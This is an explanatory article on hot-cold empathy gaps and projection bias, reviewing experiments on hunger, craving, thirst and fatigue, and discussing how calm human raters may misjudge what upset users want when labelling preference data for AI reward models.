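# Hot-cold empathy gaps in people who rate AI replies to upset or tempted users

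## What a hot state is, and who rates replies to upset users

A hot-cold empathy gap is the error people make when they are in one emotional or bodily state and misjudge what they or someone else would want in a different one. A hot state is a condition such as anger, craving, hunger, pain, distress or exhaustion that changes what a person wants while it lasts. A cold state is a calm one, with no such drive or emotion active. For example, someone who has just eaten a large dinner may feel sure of keeping to a diet tomorrow, and a rested manager may underestimate how hard one more hour of work would be for an exhausted team.

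The error matters for artificial intelligence because developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude with the help of raters, people a company pays or asks to judge the assistants' replies. Some of those replies answer users who are furious, frightened or worn out, while the rater usually reads the exchange during an ordinary working day. If calm people misjudge what upset people want, training may pass some of that misjudgment on to the assistant.

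### Hot states and the two directions of the gap

Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that we cannot sense a brother's agony on the rack while we ourselves are comfortable, and that we can only imagine ourselves in his place. The modern research starts with *Out of Control* (1996), an essay by George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, on why people knowingly act against their own interest. He attributed this to what he called visceral factors: hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, and drug cravings. These factors feel good or (more often) bad in themselves, and they also change how much a person wants one thing compared with another. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and also makes people want to be aggressive.

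Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the change tends to last. Visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances without changing the person's underlying dispositions. So a person can want different things a few hours apart without having changed her mind.

A hot state is not in itself irrational. Loewenstein thought that rational choice has to take visceral factors into account. A hungry person should eat, and a slightly sleepy person can reasonably go home early. Strong visceral factors cause trouble because they narrow attention. They draw a person towards whatever would relieve the state and away from other people's interests, and they shorten the person's time horizon, though only for some things. Loewenstein argued that a hungry person grows impatient about food but would probably trade money now against money later just as a sated person does. By the same reasoning,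 a furious user may think clearly about her rent or her work and be impatient only about the message she wants to send, so her anger may not show in her writing.

In the cold-to-hot gap, a calm person underestimates the influence of a hot state. Loewenstein illustrates it with a 1984 study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they would want anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather do without it, but once they were in labour and in pain, most changed their minds, including women who had given birth before. Loewenstein took this to mean that the women, while calm, had given too little weight to the pain to come. The choices alone don't establish that the later decision was better. The same problem arises when someone has to decide whether an assistant should serve what a user wants when calm or what they want in a hot state.

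He also wrote the claim down formally. Let v(x, a, t) be the value a person places on an option x, when the relevant visceral factor stands at strength a and the option lies t away in time, and let v̂ be the value she predicts in advance. Suppose she predicts that two options will be worth the same to her when the moment comes, one of them under a strong visceral factor a\* and the other under a weaker one a:

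v̂(x\*, a\*, 0) = v̂(x, a, 0)

Loewenstein's proposition is that the actual values will then be unequal:

v(x\*, a\*, 0) > v(x, a, 0)

People who enter a hotter state value what it makes attractive more than they had predicted. The inequality shows the direction of this error but not its size. Economists later quantified it with a model called projection bias, in which a predicted want lies somewhere between the true future want and the present one. Loewenstein called his seven claims propositions to mark them as tentative, though he thought existing research gave all of them some support.

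In the hot-to-cold gap, a person in a hot state overestimates how long the present want will last. Loewenstein's example was an aggrieved woman who cannot take revenge at once and so plans to take it later, even though she knows "intellectually" that her anger will probably pass. He offered this as a likely case, without data, and thought the influence of present feelings on plans for a calmer future was "probably a minor effect" compared with the others on his list. By 2005 he was describing both gaps together, saying that calm people fail to appreciate how hot states will change their preferences, and that people in hot states overestimate how stable their current preferences are.

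There is still less evidence for the hot-to-cold gap, in which an angry person misjudges her calmer self, than for the cold-to-hot gap, in which a calm person misjudges his angrier one. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) found fewer demonstrations of the hot-to-cold gap in *Changing Places*, a long review of the experiments. They suspected, reasonably, that researchers had focused on practical problems that start in the heat of the moment, such as addiction and sexual arousal.

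### Judging oneself and judging someone else

Loewenstein's last proposition extended the others, which concerned one person at different times, to how we treat other people. He suggested that we relate to them much as we relate to our later selves. When we decide for someone else, we give little weight to the hunger, pain or anger they are feeling, and we underestimate how much it will drive their behavior.

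Van Boven and colleagues proposed the dual judgment model to explain this. To predict how another person would react in an emotional situation, people first estimate how they would react themselves, then adjust for the differences they see between themselves and that person. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied the adjustment. The 2013 review attributed much of the error to the first estimate, because a calm person who misjudges how he would behave when furious will carry that mistake over to his predictions about everyone else, even if he judges well how they differ from him.

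People seem to use themselves as a model for others even when their own experience is a poor guide. Van Boven and colleagues had 139 undergraduates read about either Tom, a businessman treated for testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died during a long and difficult birth. The students then rated how far they had imagined themselves in that person's place, on a scale from −3 (not at all) to +3 (it was their main strategy). Women reading about Tom averaged +1.27 and men reading about Sheila +0.98, which is lower than students of the matching sex but well above the midpoint. Self-reports are weak evidence of how people actually reach an answer, but these suggest that readers who have never been in a writer's situation still consult their own imagined reaction to it and treat it as informative.

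Some states may be easier to imagine than others. Loewenstein argued that anger often has a definite cause, such as an insult, and that a person can bring back some of the anger by recalling it. Sadness or depression without an obvious cause is harder to bring back this way. If the same is true for a stranger reading about the insult, a rater should come closer to feeling what a user feels when she describes an argument line by line than when she writes only that she cannot go on like this.

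### From a rater's choice to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method in detail. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output. Most of the prompts were requests that customers had typed into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote some themselves. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies from the model. Each pair of replies in a ranking yields a preference label, which records that a rater preferred one of two replies to the same message. A ranking of four replies therefore yields six labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

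The team then trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model is a model that takes in a message and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them matches the log odds that a rater would prefer the one reply to the other. In symbols, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the modelled chance that a rater prefers B is

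σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If eight raters in ten prefer B, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and if they split evenly, it is zero. In the last stage, the assistant writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A preference label doesn't record the rater's reasons, so if raters regularly misread users' moods, the scores reflect those mistakes as well as the raters' sound judgments.

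Developers have added a good deal to this recipe since 2022. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They note that training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role and most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

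### Why the rater is usually calm

Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to do their best to infer what the user who wrote a prompt intended, and to skip the prompt if its task was very unclear. They acknowledged that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so a contractor could misread what a user meant. They were concerned with ambiguous requests, but the rater's mood can also differ from the user's. The user is writing late at night, still going over the argument, with her partner in the next room. The rater has her text, a set of candidate replies and another task after this one. His circumstances suggest he is calm, but the training data don't record his mood, and raters do get tired or upset, sometimes by the material itself. Even then, a rater seldom shares this user's anger at her partner.

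A first-person rating is a judgment of a reply by the person who wrote the message it answers, and a reader rating is a judgment of the same reply by someone who only reads the exchange. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on reader ratings, except where a contractor happened to rank replies to a prompt they had written themselves.

Agreement among raters does not show that they understand what an upset or tempted user feels. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. So the preferences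 were not peculiar to a few individuals. But everyone in these comparisons was a reader. If calm readers all underestimate how strongly a feeling or temptation pulls on the user, they will agree with each other about it, and the agreement rates will be just as high.

### A furious message at 1 a.m.

Suppose that at 1 a.m., after an argument, a user asks an assistant to write a furious message to her partner. Reply A is a well-written version of that message. Reply B says her anger is understandable and suggests waiting until morning before she sends anything. The following week, a rater sees the request and both replies and marks one as better. This case involves four verdicts on A and B, which can all differ.

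Her in-the-moment want is what she would choose while in the hot state. Here that is almost certainly A, since she asked for it. Van Boven and colleagues cite research in which anger made people more certain of their conclusions and readier to act on them, so she may see B as an obstacle. The hot-to-cold gap makes this worse. She expects to be just as angry at breakfast, so waiting seems pointless to her.

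Her considered standard is what she endorses when calm, before or after the episode, and it will often be B. The closest thing to a field record of such cases comes from Sharma and colleagues. They found about 50 instances in which users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many of these users then told the assistant that they regretted it, and a recurring phrase was "it wasn't me". The researchers stress that such cases were very rare in their data. Their method could detect regret only when a user voiced it in the same conversation, so it misses users who regretted the message later, as well as those who were glad they sent it. The summaries cover dating tactics as well as quarrels, and they don't show how many of the senders were in a hot state when they asked for help.

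So the considered standard is not automatically B. The partner may have behaved badly for years, and the user may think, on calm reflection, that the message was overdue. The user's calm judgment is not unbiased either. Loewenstein proposed that people forget over time how strongly a visceral factor acted on them, so their own past behavior comes to puzzle them. A woman who looks back at noon and cannot understand why she acted as she did is herself on the cold side of the gap, and she may give too little weight to a real grievance.

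The rater is guessing at one of these two, and the label does not show which. A clinician instead judges what helps the user, whatever she wants at the time. Clinicians may disagree, and one might reject both replies, A because it gives her a way to do harm and B because it never asks whether she is safe at home. Another might have her write the whole furious message and keep it in a drawer.

Suppose a user wanted reply A at 1 a.m. but endorses reply B the next day, and the rater marks B as better. His label is wrong as a prediction of what she wanted in the moment but right as a prediction of her considered standard. If he had marked A, the reverse would be true. A study that compares raters with users can therefore report that raters do well or badly from the same labels, depending on when it asked the users.

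The hot-cold empathy gap is a bigger problem when a calm rater guesses what the user wanted at 1 a.m. than when he guesses what standard she would apply once calm. When he guesses at her calm standard, he may still get her wrong, because he does not know her marriage or share her values, but he is at least in the same state as the person he is judging. When he guesses what she wanted at 1 a.m., he must also imagine a state he is not in, and the cold-to-hot gap makes him err in one direction, so he will overestimate how much B would have satisfied her. The same error can spoil his judgment of B even when B is the reply she later endorses. B leaves her to get through the hours until morning, and a calm rater will tend to underestimate how hard those hours are. He may therefore see little difference between a version of B that helps her get through the night and one that merely tells her to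 sleep on it.

Two raters can also mark B for different reasons. One wrongly believes that the user would have been happy with B. The other knows that she wanted A but marks B because he thinks A would harm her. Their labels are identical, even though the second rater has no empathy gap. A researcher who wants to measure the gap therefore has to ask raters what they think the user wants, separately from which reply they think is best.

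When users rate replies themselves, nobody has to guess what they wanted in the moment, and developers already collect such ratings through thumbs-up buttons. But these ratings don't establish what users would want on reflection. In feedback submitted by Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. We would expect this if people approve in the moment of things they would not endorse later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust wish to defer to someone else's judgment. A thumbs-up also doesn't record what state the user was in.

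The rater's instructions also affect what he tries to guess. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm when the two conflicted. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. A conscientious contractor rating replies to the 1 a.m. request might well have marked A under the training rules and B under the evaluation rules without changing his mind about the user.

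## Hunger and craving: how people mispredict their own wants

Seven years after his essay on visceral factors, Loewenstein and two other economists published a model that describes the size of the hot-cold empathy gap with a single number. Most of the experiments that help estimate that number concern food and drugs, because a researcher can have people skip a meal or go without cigarettes, ask what they will want in a few days, and then see what they choose when the day comes.

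### The projection bias model

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, started from a regularity in earlier studies. People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. Someone who sits down to dinner hungry knows she will be less hungry by the end of the meal, and she orders too much anyway. The economists wrote her prediction as a weighted average of two values:

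ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

A hungry diner is predicting how much she will value a dessert at the end of her meal, when she will be full. Here c is what she will consume (the dessert), s is her state when she eats it, and s′ is her state now. Utility, written u, is how much a person values something, so u(c, s) is what the dessert will be worth to her when she is full, and u(c, s′) is what it would be worth to her now. Her prediction of u(c, s) is ũ(c, s | s′). The number a measures the bias in that prediction, from 0 if she predicts correctly to 1 if she expects to want later exactly what she wants now.

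The 1 a.m. example shows what this can do to a choice between two replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reply A (the furious message) is worth 8 to the user while she is angry and 2 when she is calm, and that reply B (the suggestion to wait) is worth 5 while she is angry and 7 when she is calm. A calm judge with an a of 0.4 tries to predict what she wants at 1 a.m.:

A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

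B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8

He expects her to prefer B by a narrow margin, but she prefers A by 3 points. His predicted order flips at a = 0.375, where both predictions are 5.75. That threshold is her margin for A when angry divided by the sum of that margin and her margin for B when calm, or 3 / (3 + 5).

Suppose these values were on the scale of a reward model, where the difference between two scores is the log odds of preferring one reply to the other. The user at 1 a.m. would then pick A about 95 times in 100, while a calm judge choosing for her would pick B about 55 times in 100. A developer with many labels from such judges would see a near tie and could not tell it from a real split among users.

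Loewenstein and colleagues wrote the formula for one person predicting her own wants. Applying it to a rater and a user is an extension, and it assumes that the calm rater values the two replies as the calm user would. The 2003 article describes one experiment in which people predicted each other's prices. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants, who wanted $6.37 on average to sell them, while participants without a mug offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and was rewarded for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses were off by a little under half of the difference between the actual prices. Owning a mug is hardly a hot state, but the error has the form that the formula describes.

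With the same invented numbers, the angry user also misjudges herself. At 1 a.m. she is hot and predicting her calm self, so with an a of 0.4 she expects A to be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 in the morning, and B to be worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2. She correctly predicts that she will prefer B tomorrow, but she expects the margin to be 1.8 points when it is really 5. Suppose she counts tonight and tomorrow equally. Sending the message gains her 3 points tonight, and she expects to lose only 1.8 tomorrow, so she sends it. If she had known she would lose 5, she would have held off. In this example, an a of just over 0.25 is enough to cause this mistake, which is less than it takes to make the calm judge misread her.

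Loewenstein and colleagues described a similar problem for shoppers. Suppose a tent costs $120 and a shopper will use it on ten days, each worth $10 to her on average. She shouldn't buy it. But on a sunny afternoon when camping feels worth $20 a day, a shopper whose a is 0.4 expects each of those days to be worth $14, so the tent seems worth $140 and she buys it. On a dull day the same bias can make her pass up a tent worth buying, and in the model a shopper with only one chance to buy is equally likely to make either mistake. Most shoppers get many chances, though, and returning a tent is harder than buying one, so over time the bias produces too many purchases. An angry message is similar, because every bad night gives the user another chance to send it and she can't take it back.

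The economists knew their formula was too simple to be a general account. It has a single parameter for the bias, a, so it treats a person as equally bad at imagining thirst and cocaine addiction. Because a can't depend on her current state, the formula can't describe someone who knows after lunch what she will want when hungry, but when hungry is bad at predicting what she will want once full. They also allowed for a shopper who knows she buys too much on an empty stomach and still does it on every trip. A rater could likewise know about the hot-cold empathy gap in general and still be affected by it on each task.

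### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested predictions in both directions with 200 employees of banks, shops, insurance companies, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They approached people at work, offered them free snacks, and promised to return in a week with whichever snack each person chose. People chose between fruit (apples and bananas) and snacks that a separate group had judged unhealthy, such as crisps and Mars bars. The researchers never told participants it was an experiment.

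They approached half of the participants right after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. They told each person that the snack would arrive either after lunch or late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table shows the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack for the following week.

| | Snack arrives late in the afternoon (hungry) | Snack arrives after lunch (sated) |
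|---|---|---|
| Choosing while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing while sated | 56% | 26% |

(A table of counts in the original article implies 44% where this one has 42%.)

People only partly allowed for how hungry they would be. Those who had just eaten chose more junk food for a hungry afternoon than for an after-lunch visit. Among people who were hungry on both occasions, 78% chose junk food. If that rate shows what hungry people want, sated people choosing for a hungry moment fell 22 points short of it. Hungry people choosing for a sated moment were 16 points above the 26% rate among people sated on both occasions.

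Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the cold-to-hot and hot-to-cold gaps were about equal in size, but they based this on an odd comparison. They compared people in the same present state who were choosing for different future states, and reported differences of 30 and 36 points. Those differences measure how far people adjusted for the future, so a larger difference means a smaller error. The conclusion still holds because their analysis found no interaction between present and future hunger, but the 22 and 16 points measure the error better.

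A week later, the researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice. About seven in ten of those who had asked for fruit now took an unhealthy snack. Among those who had asked for an unhealthy snack, no more than 8% in any group switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen argued that people switched mostly because they give extra weight to immediate pleasure, not because they mispredicted their wants. Even people who were hungry on both occasions switched. When they chose fruit for the following week, they already felt the same hunger they would feel when the snack came.

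They illustrated this with a choice between a healthy option, which brings 25 units of value at first and 200 later, and a tempting one, which brings 100 at first and 100 later. Suppose a person counts present value in full and later value at half. If she chooses for right now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the tempting one. If she chooses in advance, both amounts lie in the future and count at half, so the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the tempting one 100. Her choice reverses even though she predicted every value correctly. Read and van Leeuwen compared such people to Ulysses, who knew he would want to follow the Sirens and wanted to stop himself.

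A difference between what people plan when calm and what they choose in the moment is not enough to establish an empathy gap. A user might tell an assistant at noon never to draft angry messages for her at night, knowing exactly how badly she will want one. If she then asks for one at 1 a.m., her request would conflict with her instruction, but she would not have mispredicted what she would want.

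Read and van Leeuwen's Amsterdam study used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, but office workers at five o'clock differ from office workers after lunch in other ways, such as tiredness. Fisher and Rangel dealt with this by modifying the experiment in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (2014). Fisher's doctoral thesis (2015) describes the modified version in full.

The researchers brought 101 Caltech students into the laboratory twice, three to five days apart and at the same time of day. Students came to each session either after fasting for four hours or soon after eating a large snack. The researchers turned away anyone whose account of their last meal didn't fit the instructions. In both sessions the students bid between $0 and $4 for the right to eat each of 50 snacks at the end of the second session, knowing whether they would be hungry or sated by then. They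 also knew they would have to stay for 20 minutes afterwards with nothing to eat except what they had bought.

The bids involved real money. At the end, the researchers drew one bid and a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the student paid the price and ate the snack. Otherwise, the student paid nothing and got nothing. Under these rules, students did best by bidding what a snack was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a bargain.

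Students who were hungry when they bid and would be hungry when they ate offered 62 cents more per snack on average than students who were sated both times. Hungry students bidding for a snack they would eat when sated offered 20 cents too much, and sated students bidding for a snack they would eat when hungry offered 19 cents too little. These errors are measured against what the same students bid in the second session, once they were in the state they had been predicting. Those second bids didn't depend on how hungry the students had been in the first session.

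Fisher reported no difference between the two errors and called the gaps symmetric. The data can't support a strong version of that claim, because each error is estimated only to within about 8 cents and the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 10 cents. The experiment does show that the hot-to-cold gap, the less studied of the two, exists in a controlled setting with real purchases.

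The students also rated how tasty and how healthy each snack was. Hungry students rated snacks as tastier, and when they bid for a sated moment they gave taste more weight than they later would. Sated students bidding for a hungry moment gave taste less weight than they later would. Healthiness ratings, and the weight students gave to healthiness, did not differ significantly between conditions. If this carries over to AI replies, a calm rater should judge a reply's accuracy or good sense about as well as an angry user would, and mainly misjudge how much relief it brings. This prediction is more specific than saying that calm raters generally fail to understand users, but experiments on hunger cannot establish it.

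### Cigarettes and heroin

Lack of experience is one possible explanation for the gap. In an earlier experiment on curiosity by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz took the chocolate much more often than those who had already tried it and become curious. Read and van Leeuwen point out that Loewenstein's group deliberately picked situations like this because participants would never have thought about them in advance. Read and van Leeuwen deliberately picked a situation as ordinary as a trip to the snack machine, and still found a substantial gap.

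Smokers are a harder test, because regular smokers have felt the craving thousands of times. Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), assigned 98 smokers to three groups. The University of Pittsburgh's press release on the study, *Trouble Quitting?*, describes the procedure. One group came to a first session after 12 hours without smoking and held a lit cigarette, which they were not to smoke, to bring on a craving. A second group smoked right up to the start of the session. Both groups then named the smallest sum they would accept to put off smoking for five minutes during a second session, when everyone would be craving a cigarette. A third group came only to the second session, as a comparison.

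At the second session, all the smokers had abstained for 12 hours and held a lit cigarette, and those who had named a price could now change it. Nearly half of those who had been calm at the first session asked for more money, compared with a quarter of those who had been craving. Some people raise their price for reasons unrelated to a change of state, such as having thought about it again, so only the excess over a quarter is evidence of a cold-to-hot gap.

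Read and van Leeuwen's point about self-control applies here too. A smoker who wants to quit might name a low price on purpose to commit himself to holding out, then give in when the craving comes. But the smokers who were craving at the first session could have done the same, and fewer of them raised their price later. Self-control is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups.

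*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a similar study by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues of people addicted to heroin. For eight weeks, the researchers followed 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute drug, buprenorphine, on a controlled schedule. The participants made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value they put on the extra dose was $35 when they chose just after a dose and $60 when they chose just before one, while craving.

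The participants also chose between money and an immediate extra dose. While craving, they valued that dose at $75, which was $15 more than they valued a dose in five days. This difference comes from having to wait, as with the workers who abandoned their fruit. It can't come from misjudging a different state, since the participants were craving when they chose and expected to be craving in five days. The difference between $35 and $60 comes from their present state. The dollar figures are rough because there were only 13 participants.

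People who have lived with a craving for years still underestimate it when they aren't feeling it. So a rater who has often been furious may be just as likely to underestimate a user's anger as one who seldom loses his temper.

The evidence on how craving affects choices in general is less consistent. A 2022 review, *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, collects studies of how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. Several of these studies tested whether smokers became more impatient when kept off cigarettes. Field and colleagues found that 30 smokers did, for both money and cigarettes. Roewer and colleagues found no effect in 37 smokers after 24 hours, and Heckman and colleagues found a tiny increase in impatience in 128 smokers after 12 hours.

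The results of Yi and Landes fit especially poorly with Loewenstein's idea that a craving person grows impatient mainly about the thing craved. After 24 hours without smoking, their 28 smokers became more impatient about hypothetical money but not about hypothetical cigarettes. These studies don't measure prediction, so they don't refute the empathy gap itself. They do suggest that a hot state's effect on choices depends on the task, and a calm person has little to mispredict where that effect is small.

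### How large the error is

Under the formula, the error in a prediction equals a times the true difference between the two states, so we can estimate a from some of these results by dividing the error by that difference. For the sated office workers, the error was 22 points and the true difference between hungry and sated choices was 52 points (78% against 26%), so a is about 0.42.

| Experiment | Who predicted | Error | True difference | Implied a |
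|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen | Sated people, for a hungry moment | 22 points | 52 points | 0.42 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Hungry people, for a sated moment | 16 points | 52 points | 0.31 |
| Fisher | Sated people, for a hungry moment | 19 cents | 62 cents | 0.31 |
| Fisher | Hungry people, for a sated moment | 20 cents | 62 cents | 0.32 |
| Mugs, in Loewenstein and colleagues | Buyers, guessing owners' prices | $1.98 | $4.52 | 0.44 |
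| Mugs, in Loewenstein and colleagues | Owners, guessing buyers' prices | $2.08 | $4.52 | 0.46 |

These figures are rough. The office workers' numbers are shares of people, not measures of how much each person values a snack. In the Caltech experiment, the margin of 8 cents around each error would allow values of a from about 0.2 to more than 0.4. Still, the values are fairly close together, even though the two studies of hunger used different methods, populations and foods.

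The heroin figures suggest a higher a. If a craving person's $60 is the true value of the later dose, a prediction of $35 implies an a of at least 0.42. This minimum assumes that an extra dose is worth nothing to someone who has just had one, and a is higher if the dose is worth anything. The smoking results can't be converted in this way, because the share of people who raised their price does not show how much they raised it.

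Under the formula, a calm judge picks the wrong reply for an angry user only if her calm preference for B is stronger than her angry preference for A by a factor of more than (1 − a) / a. If a is between 0.3 and 0.45, that threshold falls from about 2.3 to about 1.2 as a rises. In the 1 a.m. example the factor is 5 / 3, or about 1.7, so he would be right about her if a were 0.3 and wrong if it were 0.45.

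So a calm rater can often guess correctly that an angry person wants the angry reply. He will mostly go wrong when he likes the calm reply much more than she likes the angry one. That will be common, because a reply that merely annoys a furious person can seem obviously wise to a calm one.

Nobody in these experiments was angry, and hardly anyone was suffering. Four hours without food produces only a mild hot state, and only a snack was at stake. The formula uses the same a for every state, but this was meant as a simplification. An a of 0.3 or 0.4 for everyday appetite is a reasonable starting point for fury or despair, though the true value could well be higher.

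### Choices that nobody has to live with

The office workers got their snacks and the Caltech students paid for theirs, but a rater's choices are all hypothetical. He doesn't have to lie awake until morning after choosing reply B, or face the partner at breakfast after choosing reply A.

Economists have repeatedly found that people choose differently when their choices have no real consequences. Usually, people say they would pay more for something than they really will. This may be because they overrate a product they are only imagining, or because they feel too little of the pain of paying when the money is imaginary. Experiments with things people like can't separate these explanations, because both raise the price people say they would pay.

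Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, separated two explanations for why people offer too much in hypothetical choices by having them pay to avoid something unpleasant. If people care less about spending imaginary money, they should again offer too much. But if they underestimate disgust more than they underestimate the pain of paying, they should offer too little, because what they are paying to avoid seems less bad than it is.

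The 27 participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of 50 foods, such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi. For each one they bid between $0 and $4 for the right not to eat it. In the first block the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants to imagine that they might really have to eat the food. In the second block the choices were real. At the end the computer picked one food, and anyone who had bid too little had to eat two or three spoonfuls of it, which they all did.

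The average bid was $1.63 in the hypothetical block and $1.92 in the real one, so people undervalued the escape by about 15% when the choice was imaginary. This is the reverse of the usual bias, and it supports the idea that people underestimate a bodily reaction more than they do something abstract like spending money. Fisher found a similar split between taste and healthiness.

Every participant did the hypothetical block first, so the order of the blocks might explain the difference between hypothetical and real bids. Kang and Camerer chose this order because they feared that making real choices first would change how people approached the hypothetical ones. They argued that seeing the same foods twice should make people repeat their earlier bids and so shrink the difference. That is plausible, but seeing pigs' feet again could also make people keener to avoid them. In an earlier experiment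 with things people wanted to buy, Kang and colleagues found a difference between hypothetical and real choices whichever came first.

The brain scans add less than the title suggests, and they are weaker evidence for a hot-cold empathy gap than the bids. Participants' brains were more active overall during the hypothetical choices. This surprised the researchers, but it may only reflect that people had become used to the pictures by the second block, when the choices were real. Activity in areas that researchers associate with value, disgust and threat tracked the size of the bids more closely in the real choices than in the hypothetical ones. But that activity was stronger for the foods that people bid least to avoid. Kang and Camerer speculated that participants expected to end up eating these foods, while they could count on having bought their way out of the worst ones.

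The hypothetical block may be the most useful part of the experiment for raters. Kang and Camerer asked people to imagine facing the real consequence, and those people still undervalued avoiding it. A rater told to imagine that he wrote the user's message is in much the same position as someone trying to feel sick by looking at a photograph of an oyster.

The average hypothetical and real bids for the 50 foods still correlated at 0.91, so people who were only imagining could tell the worst foods from the merely unpleasant ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because if a rater underrates the relief from both replies by about the same amount, the error won't change the preference label. It distorts the label when one reply offers relief now and the other offers good sense, as A and B do.

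People can also make hypothetical choices that flatter themselves. Kang and Camerer cite FeldmanHall and colleagues, who found that people say they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they do give up when the shocks are real. A rater gives up nothing by recommending patience to an angry stranger, so when he marks B, he may be choosing the reply he would like to think he would want at 1 a.m.

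## Thirst, fatigue and pain: how people misjudge someone else's state

Most people in the hunger and craving experiments were predicting their own wants, but a rater has to judge a stranger. Psychologists have studied judgments of other people by putting some participants into a mild hot state, leaving others calm, and asking both groups about the same situation or person. If the groups answer differently, their own states have affected how they judge someone else.

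### Thirst and the lost hikers

Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) approached people just before or just after vigorous exercise and asked them about being lost in a forest without food or water. In his University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Thinking about feeling*, Nordgren (2007) reports that people who had just exercised, and were presumably thirsty, wished they had brought more water. People who had yet to exercise were more inclined to wish for food. Both groups imagined the same forest, so the difference came from their own physical state. Under the dual judgment model, people predicting a stranger's reaction also begin by imagining their own.

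Other researchers have since found the effect in judgments clearly about other people. In *More Than Skin Deep*, O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) found that people who were outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) made people thirsty and found that they projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they had not been able to quench it. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* partially replicated a related effect, in which thirst today affects what adults choose to drink tomorrow.

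### Tired people explaining a bad exam

Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006), in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, asked tired and rested people to explain someone's behavior. They had 78 Amsterdam undergraduates memorize nine-digit numbers for ten minutes, for twenty minutes, or not at all. Everyone then read about a student who had studied less for a test than he planned. He blamed fatigue, while his parents suggested other causes, such as a lack of motivation. Participants rated the influence of fatigue, discipline, motivation and willpower from 1 (not at all influential) to 7 (extremely influential), and the researchers averaged the last three ratings into one score for character.

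Rested students rated character at 4.78 and fatigue at 4.00. Students who had memorized for twenty minutes rated character at 3.56 and fatigue at 5.54, and those who had memorized for ten minutes fell in between. The most tired students' fatigue ratings were about 1.4 standard deviations higher than the rested students', which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment, though each group had only about 26 people.

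Suppose a user writes that she has shouted at her children again and has hardly slept all week. One reply helps her find a way to rest, and another teaches her techniques for staying disciplined. If a rested rater reasons as the rested students did, he will lean towards the advice on discipline. He would then be misjudging why she shouted, and he could do so even if he knew exactly which reply she wanted.

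### Blame

Tired people may also be kinder to someone who behaves badly when exhausted. In an experiment in Nordgren's thesis, 102 students did either the twenty-minute memory task or a short, easy version of it. They then read about a mother who had been up most of the night with a teething baby. When a cashier refused to let her have baby formula because she was five cents short, she shouted racial slurs at the cashier, who belonged to an ethnic minority. Tired participants rated their compassion for her at 4.35 out of 7, and rested ones at 3.66. Both groups still disapproved of her behavior, rating it on average 2.73 (tired) and 2.02 (rested) on a seven-point scale.

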